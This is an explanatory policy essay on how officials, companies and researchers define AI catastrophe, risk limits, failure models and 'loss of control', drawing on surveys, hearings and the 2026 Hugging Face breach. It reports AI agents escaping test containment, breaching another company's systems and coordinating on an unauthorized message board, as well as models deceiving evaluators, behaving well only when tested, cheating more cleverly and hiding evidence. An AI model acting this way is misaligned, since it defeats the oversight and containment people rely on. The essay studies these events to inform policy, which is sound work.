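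Cruz did not claim that AI was harmless. On his podcast he had asked Elon Musk about the risk of killer robots destroying humanity, and Musk put it at 20% within a decade. Cruz replied, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese". The remark was partly a joke and doesn't show what Congress as a whole thinks, but there is a serious argument behind it. If the danger will arrive whoever builds the technology, slowing down American companies gives up their lead without making anyone safer. People who favor safety rules tend to believe that restraint by the leading country would reduce the danger, because its companies are the nearest to building the most dangerous systems, or because other countries might follow. This part of the dispute is a difference of belief, which events such as a successful agreement with China could change.

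The two meanings of catastrophe would conflict most in an emergency. After the hospital attack, an official who thinks of catastrophe as mass death would probably want the model switched off until somebody understood what had happened. An official who thinks of it as losing to China might see a month without the country's best model as the greater danger. Losing to China also has no threshold comparable to a count of 51 deaths. No agency could certify the day the United States lost the race, so no rule could require anyone to report it.

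Both kinds of official ought to care about the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy. If Chinese spies stole an American company's best model, the theft might help China's position more than years of lighter regulation could undo. Yet the state laws require companies to report such a theft only if it leads to death or injury. The EU code gives signatories five days to report it.

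Companies' own rules can also make the risk they accept depend on what their competitors do. Fortune (2025) reported in April that OpenAI would consider releasing a model it judged to pose a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. This has some logic, because a second dangerous model adds less danger than the first, but if every company adopted the rule, the least careful company would set the limit for all.

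### How much risk the IST respondents would accept

The laws define how large a harm has to be, but not how probable. State laws require a "catastrophic risk" to be foreseeable and material but give no percentage, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for judging when a model's abilities could pose one. IST asked its respondents what numerical chance of catastrophe would be worth accepting for the economic and strategic gains of leading in AI, which is close to the choice that Cruz's argument implies.

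Their answers varied widely. While 35% put the limit below 1%, 26% put it at 5% or higher, including 12% who put it at 20% or higher. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit, which leaves about 15% between 1% and 5%. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues interpret this as disagreement about both where the limit should be and whether a number can define it.

Even the most cautious answer, "below 1%", could allow for many deaths. If respondents were thinking of the 10 million deaths in the survey's earlier question, a 1% chance of catastrophe means at least 100,000 expected deaths, about as many as in nearly 2,000 incidents just above California's threshold. Presumably few of the people who chose "below 1%" would have accepted the risk if it had been put to them in those terms, though anyone who meant "as near to zero as possible" had no lower range to choose.

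Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers about both the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 and the highest chance that society should accept.

| Estimated risk compared with the person's own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 45% | 25 |
| In the same range | 16% | 9 |
| In a lower range | 39% | 22 |

The report's headline figure, that 61% of respondents who gave both answers put the risk at or above their own limit, is correct. Elsewhere the report claims that most of them put the risk above their limit, but only 45% did. The nine people in the middle row could be on either side, since someone who chose the range from 1% to 5% for both questions may think that the risk is 2% and the limit 4%. The foreword, by the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, bases its claim on "conversations with over 100 experts",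 but half of them are missing from this comparison. Of all 111 respondents, 34, or 31%, are known to have put the risk at or above their limit. The people who skipped a question may have thought just as hard and decided that it had no numerical answer.

Still, 25 people, most of whom work or have worked in national security, think the country is running a greater risk of mass death than it should accept, even to lead in AI. Their view is closer to that of many safety researchers than to Cruz's. The sample leaned towards people already interested in AI risk, so it doesn't show how common this view is among officials.

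### Whether a numerical limit means anything

Shanahan and Reiner compare their survey to a decision from 1942, when the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate the odds that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere and then decide whether to go ahead. They wanted a "Compton Constant" for AI, a number that would reflect both the odds of catastrophe and how officials weigh the danger against the benefits. The comparison makes such a number seem easier to estimate than it is, because physicists knew enough about nuclear reactions to calculate whether such a fire could sustain itself, while nobody can calculate what a future AI system will do.

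The main objection to any numerical limit is that nobody can reliably measure the risk. Regulators can hold airliners to roughly one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours because engineers can test parts until they break and count failures over millions of flights. No AI catastrophe on IST's scale has happened, so there is nothing to count, and if none happens by 2050, that will not refute someone who put the chance at 5%. Estimates also differ widely among people who have studied the question. If a government sets the limit at 1% for a new model, the developer might estimate the risk at 0.3% and an independent laboratory at 3%. The model could then be released under the developer's estimate but not under the laboratory's. The decision would depend on whose estimate counts, which the government could have settled without a percentage.

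A risk limit also has to state what it applies to, and the IST question specified only society as a whole. A 1% chance of catastrophe could apply to each model, each company, each year or the whole period to 2050. If the industry accepted a 0.1% risk for each release and made ten releases a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2050 would be about 21%, assuming the risks were independent. Two people could therefore both accept "0.1%", one for each release and the other for the whole period, while the total risks they accept differ by a factor of about two hundred.

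People who defend numerical limits have a good reply to part of this. A limit can constrain someone's thinking even if the estimates are guesses. A respondent who puts the risk at 10% and the limit at 1% has to revise one of those figures or stop supporting the present course, and she may not have noticed the conflict until she wrote them down. A limit stated only as "unacceptable risk" would not require her to make that choice. Researchers can also measure some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe, such as how much a model helps a novice with a laboratory procedure, or how often it evades monitoring in a test. That evidence may be good enough to distinguish a 10% risk from a 0.01% one, but it is hard to see how it could distinguish 0.5% from 2%. That precision would matter for the half of IST's respondents who put their limits below 5%.

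A numerical limit is meaningful as a statement of how much danger a person would accept for how much benefit, and officials and companies would understand one another better if more of them gave one. But it would be a poor trigger for action. In the hours after the hospital attack, nobody could establish whether the risk of something far worse had risen from 0.8% to 1.2%, so a rule that depended on the answer would have left people arguing when they needed to know what to do.

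Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest that the more urgent question may be which actions should be off-limits whatever the odds. Their respondents agreed much more readily on those. Given IST's list of possible red lines, 96% agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, 70% that AI should not start military actions on its own that could escalate a conflict between states, and 67% that it should not conduct cyber operations on its own. A ban on AI in mass surveillance got the least support, at 52%. The survey exaggerates the difference in agreement, because respondents could endorse any number of red lines but give only one limit on acceptable risk. Still, if an agent broke into a hospital network without anyone's permission, an engineer, a safety researcher and an official could all see that it had crossed the line on cyber operations. Their estimates of the odds would still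 matter when they decided where to put the lines, but they could argue about those months before an emergency.

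## How each group expects AI to fail

People who agree on how many deaths make a catastrophe can still disagree about how AI would cause them. One person might expect a terrorist to use a chatbot, while another expects a system to escape its developers' control. Each has a failure model, an account of the steps by which AI would cause serious harm, and this model will influence what they look for and whom they call in an emergency.

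Five ideas of how AI could fail recur in statements by lab staff, safety researchers and officials, and many people hold several of them. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes a bill, sponsored by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents". These could include loss of control, foreign adversaries weaponizing a system, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition or the labor market.

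### Five chains of events

In deliberate misuse, someone already wants to do harm but lacks the skill, staff or time. They get a capable model through an ordinary account, a stolen copy or a free download, and use it to do the work they couldn't. The attack succeeds because the victim had prepared for slower or less skilled attackers.

Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, described such an attempt under oath on September 30, 2026, at "Rogue AI", a Senate subcommittee hearing that Hawley called after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. An AI system had pointed an attacker toward the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default credentials. Gaudette said that AI wasn't necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but was "compressing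 time and lowering the barrier to entry" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* covers a larger case, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's Claude for largely autonomous espionage against about 30 targets. A House hearing examined the case in December 2025. The model carried out most of the operation, but people had set the goal, so blocking those people was a sensible response. Defenders may also want to use the same model. New Kerala (2026) quotes Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as saying that an agent able to find unknown software flaws protects the country when defenders use it but exposes the country when attackers do.

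A capable system that pursues its own ends can cause harm that nobody intended. Developers reward the system for good results, but it learns to seek something slightly different from what they meant, such as a high score by any means. It behaves well when it can tell it is being tested. Once it has longer tasks and more access, it takes steps its operators would forbid and hides them. In the worst case, it gains so many resources that people can no longer stop it.

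Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, told senators that researchers already see models knowingly deceive people while pursuing other goals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads a small forecasting nonprofit, said people will find this harder to notice because models increasingly understand when someone is evaluating them, their written reasoning is becoming less informative, and they are getting good enough at hacking to cover up evidence (*Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, 2026). Paul Christiano, who has worked at OpenAI and in the US government, argues in his lectures that penalizing cheating may not solve the problem, because models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly (*One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin, 2026).

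Hawley prefers a plainer account, in which a company designs a product carelessly, a customer relies on it, and it does damage. "At the end of the day, they're a product," he said at the hearing, and if one crashes an emergency room or shuts down a bank, its makers should be responsible. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he did not know whether AI threatened humanity's existence and was tired of executives' "talk about the end of the world, but don’t blame us". Earlier that month, however, he had cited the fear of extinction in a letter to OpenAI. According to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*, the letter referred to three Anthropic researchers who saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade. He may have considered such warnings grounds for an investigation without accepting them himself.

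People who share the product model can still disagree about when a company should pay for harm. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, recommended strict liability when AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A victim would not have to prove that the company was at fault. The bill Hawley announced would make companies liable for *reckless* design, so a victim would have to show that the company had ignored a serious risk. His slogan, "if you break it, you pay for it", sounds more like strict liability, and *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) described his position as strict liability. A careful company that did not foresee an accident would have to pay under Ohm's rule but probably not under Hawley's.

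Gradual surrender can happen even if no one means harm and the AI works as intended. AI does a job well, so people check it less. They start to rely on AI to summarize what the AI did, and the staff who could have done the job themselves leave or lose practice. Eventually people can't take back control of the decisions, though they never chose to give it up. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that agents work so fast and in such volume that people often can't supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Kokotajlo quoted OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, who had written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". These reports of the early steps come from people in a position to know, but the later steps are a forecast.

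In a race, each competitor would like to test for longer but fears that a rival will use the time to pull ahead, so they all cut corners, which makes every other failure more likely. Kokotajlo talked about a race between companies. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and suggested that cutting this to, say, 10% would slow their race to automate research. Most senators talked about a race between countries. Joni Ernst, a Republican from Iowa, said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause."

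| Failure model | First visible sign | Who could stop it | Response it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Odd requests from an account, or a break-in at the victim | The company running the model, the victim's security staff, police | Block the user, repair the weakness, warn other targets |
| A system pursuing its own ends | An agent's actions don't match its task or its own report | The company, while it still controls the machines | Isolate the system, keep the logs, check its copies and relatives |
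| An unreliable product | Complaints, errors or outages among customers | The maker, its customers, regulators and courts | Recall or repair it and compensate victims |
| Gradual surrender of decisions | Staff approve decisions that they can't explain | Managers, boards and legislators, while people still have the skills | Reserve some decisions for people and keep them in practice |
| A race between firms or states | Developers shorten tests or drop promises, citing a rival | Governments, or the rivals together | Joint limits that each side can check, or, for those who fear losing more, greater speed |

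So far, a US government power to stop an AI system has only been proposed. In July 2026, two House members introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model's shutdown (Henrys, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*).

Some of the responses in the table also conflict with one another. Hawley said "no, no, no" to proposals for an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies work together, because he saw it as permission to collude. Someone who fears a race may see an agreement between companies to slow down as the best remedy available, while someone who thinks the problem is careless manufacturers would see it as a cartel.

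### A bank outage

Suppose an AI agent that handles a bank's payments freezes 200,000 accounts. A security official suspects that an attacker is directing the agent and wants to keep it running for an hour while he traces the connection. A safety researcher suspects that the agent is acting on its own and wants it and any copies shut down immediately. The vendor's engineer thinks the cause is a bug and wants to restore last week's version, which might overwrite the logs that would show the cause. A regulator asks whether anyone at the bank can still process payments by hand.

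None of them can tell from the frozen accounts which failure this is. They could still agree on some steps, such as copying the logs, removing the agent's power to move money and calling in staff who know the manual procedure. An attacker would notice the change, which is a drawback for the security official. But these steps are useful or at least harmless if the failure has another cause, and the bank could rehearse them in advance.

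The causes of real outages can be equally hard to tell apart. In November 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to the White House about "AI-enabled cyber threats", a phrase that covered several kinds of failure. According to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), their examples included flaws that AI had discovered in a common programming language, rogue AI disrupting banking services, and a Chinese-developed model that tried to contact a server in China during a test. At about the same time, a series of other outages stopped US air travel and interfered with services at JPMorgan Chase. The country's top homeland security official blamed the outages on aging computers rather than cyberattacks.

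### Officials in Europe and China

Officials outside the United States recognize the same dangers, but their laws and institutions emphasize different ones. At Bletchley Park in 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including Britain, the United States and China, signed a declaration that serious risks could come from deliberate misuse of AI or from unintended problems controlling it. Britain's AI Security Institute still works on both.

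The EU has gone furthest in treating AI as a product. The AI Act takes much of its structure from safety rules for goods such as machinery, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software. If a product goes on the market after December 9, 2026, an injured person will have to prove that it was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was at fault. European law will therefore be closer to Ohm's advice than Hawley's bill would be.

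China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework in 2024 that lists cyberattacks, weapons and the possibility that AI will one day try to seize control from people among the dangers. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes, and he warned against disorderly competition between countries. Such statements are partly for foreign audiences, so they are weak evidence of what a Chinese ministry would do in a crisis, but they are some evidence that Beijing sees danger in AI. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, reached a similar conclusion at the Senate hearing, where he doubted that a government that severely restricts the internet would let rogue agents "go crazy" in its own society. That is a good argument about AI inside China, but a government can restrain AI at home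 and still race to build it for its armed forces.

### What the companies said in New York

On October 5, 2026, the New York City Council questioned four representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta under oath. Three worked on policy, and the fourth, Logan Graham, leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities. According to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’ in NYC hearing* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after the council threatened to subpoena them.

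New York City Council speaker Julie Menin asked each of four AI companies to "quantify the risk posed by AI" in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI answered, "I don't know", and added that it didn't matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none of these was "remotely acceptable". Menin called this "flippant at best", according to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). She later said she took it that none of the companies could put a number on the risk.

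Dwyer proposed a different test, that companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that people can keep it under control. The wording reflects a worry about a system pursuing its own ends. The test still raises Menin's question, because a strong case is one that is unlikely to be wrong, and somebody has to judge how unlikely. But her question was hard to answer because it covered both misuse and takeover, and the risk of misuse is easier to measure. She might have learned more by asking about each separately.

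Alice Friend of Google said that "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". This works well for misuse, where prosecutors have a person to charge, but much less well for an AI agent acting alone, because criminal laws traditionally depend on proving human intent, as Ohm had told the Senate. The council also asked about Sam Altman's remark to Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. According to Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*, Dwyer replied that some risks are clearly unacceptable, but that as many people as possible should have the technology. Altman and Dwyer may agree, if he meant ordinary product harms and she meant catastrophes.

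Former employees gave a much darker account. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic the month before, thought it "more likely than not" that people would lose control of AI on the current path, and said that this could end in human extinction. He testified at Menin's request, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*, so he and the other former employees who spoke are not a representative sample of lab staff.

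Menin also asked how to balance AI development against competition with China. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, replied that China was not the only potential adversary, and that "with reasonably high chance" American companies were building another at home, "which is misaligned AI". He described a safety researcher's view of how AI could fail in words that officials use for foreign states. This may have helped his audience grasp the danger, but the word "adversary" could also lead them to look for a hostile plan, when the first sign of misalignment is more likely to be an agent that fakes a test result.

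### How safety researchers differed in 2023

A few years earlier, Turner had rejected the idea he presented to the council. He was one of 17 safety experts interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research nonprofit FAR AI. He thought AI might take over, but only if a person told it to. In his experience, language models usually did what people meant, even when the request was short and careless. He considered the arguments for a pause baseless. Agents can now finish tasks that would take an expert days, and he sounds much more worried. An official who had used the interview to predict his advice in an emergency would have been badly wrong.

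Seven of the 17 people interviewed at least partly accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI, and two explicitly disagreed with it. The other eight may also have had views on it, but the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone. He chose people partly to get a range of opinions and seniority and partly because he could reach them. All of them took the risk of an existential catastrophe at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was available. The counts therefore don't measure how common each view was, but the interviews show that people in one small field could disagree widely.

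Daniel Filan imagined an economy in which AI systems gradually stop needing people, who end up in something like a wildlife preserve. Gillian Hadfield feared that AI systems that couldn't follow social and legal rules would spread through banks and courts until people lost trust in those institutions, as depositors do in a bank run. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%. She was more worried about an extreme, permanent concentration of wealth and power, which she put at about 5%, and she favored open-source AI, which anyone can download, to keep elites from controlling the technology. Another respondent saw misuse of open-source models as the greater existential threat, so the two would have disagreed about restricting them.

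Richard Ngo expected the line between misuse and misalignment to blur, and the evidence since then partly supports him. In the espionage case, people chose the goal and the model carried out most of the operation.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

To find out why AI experts disagree so widely about catastrophe, Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Of the 111 who responded, two-thirds were academics. His percentages imply that about 14 worked in industry and eight were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship program that supported his study.

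Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and some answers often went together. People who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this cluster "AI as controllable tool". In the other cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", people who expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control also tended to think that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. Many respondents fit neither cluster neatly. Overall, 77% thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought that such risks were overstated.

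The averages in this small sample suggest the professions nearly agreed that AI might resist people, and differed mainly over whether people could stop it. On whether drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge, safety researchers averaged 3.71, academics 3.35 and industry respondents 3.36. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and industry respondents 2.71.

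Field also asked how well respondents knew four concepts from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same useful things, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Respondents who knew the concept were less likely to expect AIs to be tools without goals (29%, against 41% of the others). Those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, were much less likely to think that people can always turn AI off (15% against 41%). Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

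The correlation doesn't show this. People who already fear a takeover have more reason to read about one, and safety researchers learn these terms at work. The most concerned respondents were also slightly less familiar with standard machine learning, so a skeptic could argue just as easily that fear comes from not knowing how the systems work. The effects are also small. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation. If all 111 people answered, the 21% who knew the concept were 23 people, and the gap between 29% and 41% is about three of them.

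Field did run an experiment that could help show causation. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article, then asked for their views again. Their views shifted only slightly, and the changes were not statistically significant. Only 87 people continued past the reading, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and a five-minute passage is a poor substitute for years of study. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that a short briefing would bring skeptics and worriers together before an emergency.

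Respondents also named, in their own words, some dangers that neither cluster covers. One wrote that the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and another pointed to slow harms such as rising inequality.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have made a much fuller case for treating AI as something people can control. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, uses "normal" to compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed almost everything but took decades to do so.

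They distinguish what AI can do from how widely people use it. Companies may improve their models every few months, but a hospital or a railway needs evidence of reliability, trained staff and legal cover before it gives AI any important work. Factories similarly took decades to reorganize around electric motors. AI systems gain power over the world mostly through such adoption, and businesses and regulators have strong reasons to keep them out of dangerous work until they have proved reliable in safer work. A system that badly misread its instructions would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something vital.

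Safety also does not have to depend on getting an AI system's goals exactly right. Engineers already limit what software can access, audit it, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to build resilience, with many layers of protection against many kinds of failure. They argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands to prevent a takeover would concentrate power and make the whole system more brittle. The attack in Monterrey fits their account, since an ordinary precaution defeated an AI-assisted attacker.

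One good reply is that AI companies are adopters too, and they don't have a hospital's reasons for caution. Kokotajlo testified that AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and he guessed there was a 50% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. METR later investigated AI progress at Anthropic, as Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. METR found no bottleneck that would stop the trend, but outsiders can't check this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

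Another reply is that a system that can recognize a test may pass it and still misbehave later. According to Kokotajlo, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had apparently undergone some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment evaluations. Painter's testimony also weakens the case for relying on monitoring, since people can't follow thousands of fast agents in detail. Defenders of the normal view can answer that banks already use software to check millions of payments for fraud, and that the July breach showed poor isolation, which engineers know how to improve. Both answers are reasonable, but the fraud software isn't watching for a system that tries to deceive it.

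The argument is strongest for places like hospitals, where adoption is slow, and weakest for AI companies' own research. Much depends on whether an AI system could turn abilities developed inside a company into power outside it without anyone choosing to adopt it. Hacking is the clearest way this could happen, because the target doesn't have to agree. If an agent escaped from a test, an official who sees AI as a normal technology would ask what access it had and who granted it, and would be reluctant to disrupt thousands of businesses over one misconfigured test. A safety researcher who expects agents to pursue their own ends would point out that those businesses are running copies of the same model, which could behave the same way.

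## What counts as losing control, tested on the 2026 incidents

Some people consider control of an AI system lost once it crosses a boundary that its operators set. Others reserve the phrase for the point at which nobody can get control back. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing crossed several boundaries and entered another company's systems, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out. The incident counts as a loss of control under the first definition but as a near miss under the second.

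### A boundary crossed, or control gone for good

Safety researchers at Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn runs, looked for a definition of loss of control that officials could act on. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that most existing definitions involve people no longer being able to effectively direct an AI system or intervene in what it does. Some definitions apply only to AI more intelligent than humans, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell's requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Some concern oversight (whether anyone is watching), and others concern control (whether anyone could step in).

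The difference most likely to matter in an emergency is whether control counts as lost when people could still regain it. The 2025 International AI Safety Report, written for governments by a large group of scientists, defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. The EU's code of practice asks developers to guard against people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and doesn't imply that the loss is permanent.

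The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the 2025 bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, is even looser. It defines a loss-of-control scenario with a list of alternatives, any one of which is enough. The list includes a system that departs from its operators' rules or works beyond the scope they intended, and only the last item, unpredictable behavior, mentions harm to humanity. Read literally, the definition covers a bank's chatbot that gives tax advice after the bank told it not to. The senators presumably didn't mean that, but the Department of Energy staff evaluating AI systems under the bill would have to apply the words as written.

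To clear up this confusion, Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into degrees. They scored 12 scenarios from the literature for severity (how many people are affected, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the scenario is to stop). A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain, and the harm stays below the US Department of Homeland Security's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and can be contained only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means that humanity dies out. Stix and colleagues hope that a separate name for the mild cases will keep officials from raising false alarms.

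A weakness of the scheme is that it sorts events partly by financial damage. An agent that escapes and damages a small firm counts as a deviation, but if the same agent escapes in the same way and takes down a power grid, the event may be bounded loss of control, even though people had equally little control over the agent both times. The scheme also leaves out the gradual disempowerment of humanity, which Stix and colleagues consider too uncertain to place on their axes.

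IST, the think tank behind the survey of national security practitioners, published its own definition in February 2026. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) defines loss of control as a system departing so far from its authorized limits that its operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse unintended outcomes. California's SB 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, but it doesn't define the term and counts such a loss only if it causes death or bodily injury.

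| Text | What has to happen | Harm needed? | Must the loss last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The system breaks an instruction, rule or limit, or fails in a similar way | Only for unpredictable behavior | No |
| EU code | People can't reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | No | No |
| California's reporting rule | "Loss of control", undefined | Death or bodily injury | No |
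| IST, February 2026 | The operator can't prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome | An unintended outcome | Until someone can reverse it |
| Apollo, "deviation" | People lose control briefly | Some harm or inconvenience | No |
| Apollo, "bounded" | People struggle to contain the system | Great damage | Hard to end, but possible |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | AI operates outside anyone's control | No | No clear way back |
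| Apollo, "strict" | Humanity dies out | Extinction | Yes |

Officials may also know the phrase "loss of control" from earlier jobs. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, and in car safety that a vehicle turns away from its driver's intended path. A pilot can lose control in that sense and recover seconds later. In US government rules on data, it can refer to unauthorized access to people's personal information. So a transport regulator or a privacy officer may well take "loss of control" to mean something that happens regularly, while a safety researcher who worries about takeover takes it to mean something that could happen only once.

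### What the IST respondents expected

IST asked its 111 respondents for the probability that AI will operate outside human control within ten years, and the median answer was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75% and clustered at the two ends, so few respondents gave an answer near the median.

Their other answers suggest that most of them understood the phrase in a sense closer to the EU code's than to Apollo's "strict" category. About 87% gave at least a 10% chance to AI operating outside human control within a decade, but only 26% gave that much to an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, even though that period is more than twice as long. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least 61% gave a chance of 10% or more to the first outcome but not to the second, so most of them evidently don't think that AI outside human control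 must cause mass death.

The survey closed just before the Hugging Face breach became public. If IST repeated it, respondents who count any escape from a test as losing control would have to answer 100%, while those who count only a permanent loss might not change their answers.

According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, IST also asked whether reliable warning signs would come before the arrival of an *AGI-like system*. Of the respondents, 39% were confident that they would and 39% were skeptical, with only 5% very confident. Shanahan and Reiner's foreword treats this result as a disagreement over whether people would see a loss of control coming. But an agent can escape its controls well before anyone would call it AGI, and AGI could arrive after years of notice and still be hard to control, so the even split is weak evidence about warnings of lost control.

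The written comments address loss of control more directly. Some respondents described it as a slow erosion of oversight in which people no longer know what they have handed over to AI or "what human skills atrophied". Apollo's degrees leave out this gradual surrender. Others complained that the government has no framework, threshold or process for turning a warning sign into a decision. One expected that "there will be signals" but doubted that anyone was prepared for the larger event. The survey report lists the missing process among its areas of consensus but elsewhere attributes these comments to "a smaller but insistent group", so they are better treated as the view of a worried minority.

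IST's February paper proposes part of the missing process. It borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack, in which an *indicator* is something that would signal danger and an *indication* is evidence that it has happened. The seven indicators include deceiving people, avoiding shutdown, scheming and acquiring resources without permission. Warning levels run from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (corrective measures no longer work and harm is widespread). The working group behind the paper thought that AI companies and researchers knew the specifics of the danger, while policymakers often lacked a general idea of it. Five months after the paper came out, there was a case to test the levels on.

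### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI was running internal tests of how well several models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards reduced. The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main participant was a highly capable research model that the company used only internally. The public learned about the events in stages.

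- In May, the behavior that led to the breach emerged in OpenAI's research environment, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.
- From July 11 to 13, the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it.
- On July 20, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and it announced this the next day.
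- On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent one.

Hugging Face treated the incident as a break-in. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), which draws on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation to ask it to cancel some credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, which is how OpenAI found out that its agents had carried out the attack. Hugging Face had cut off access without having to decide why an AI would do this. Later, Hugging Face employee Adrien Carreira, who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He thought it was mapping out what it could do, with some caution.

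OpenAI's description of the incident changed over five weeks. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) called it a "security incident during model evaluation" and brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models had done. By July 29 it was also working with METR and Redwood on an assessment of the models' behavior. Its August account described the models' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", and CyberScoop reports that the company blamed alignment as much as security. The change matters in practice because a security failure requires better isolation of the test, while an alignment failure also raises doubts about the training that produced the models.

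OpenAI's phrase still sets a modest standard, because it compares the models' behavior with the task they were given. Safety researchers who worry about takeover would also want to know how the agents would have responded to an attempt to stop them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises trying to understand what the agents were doing and why. Their independent report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describes a hack that agents coordinated over several days on an unauthorized message board. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

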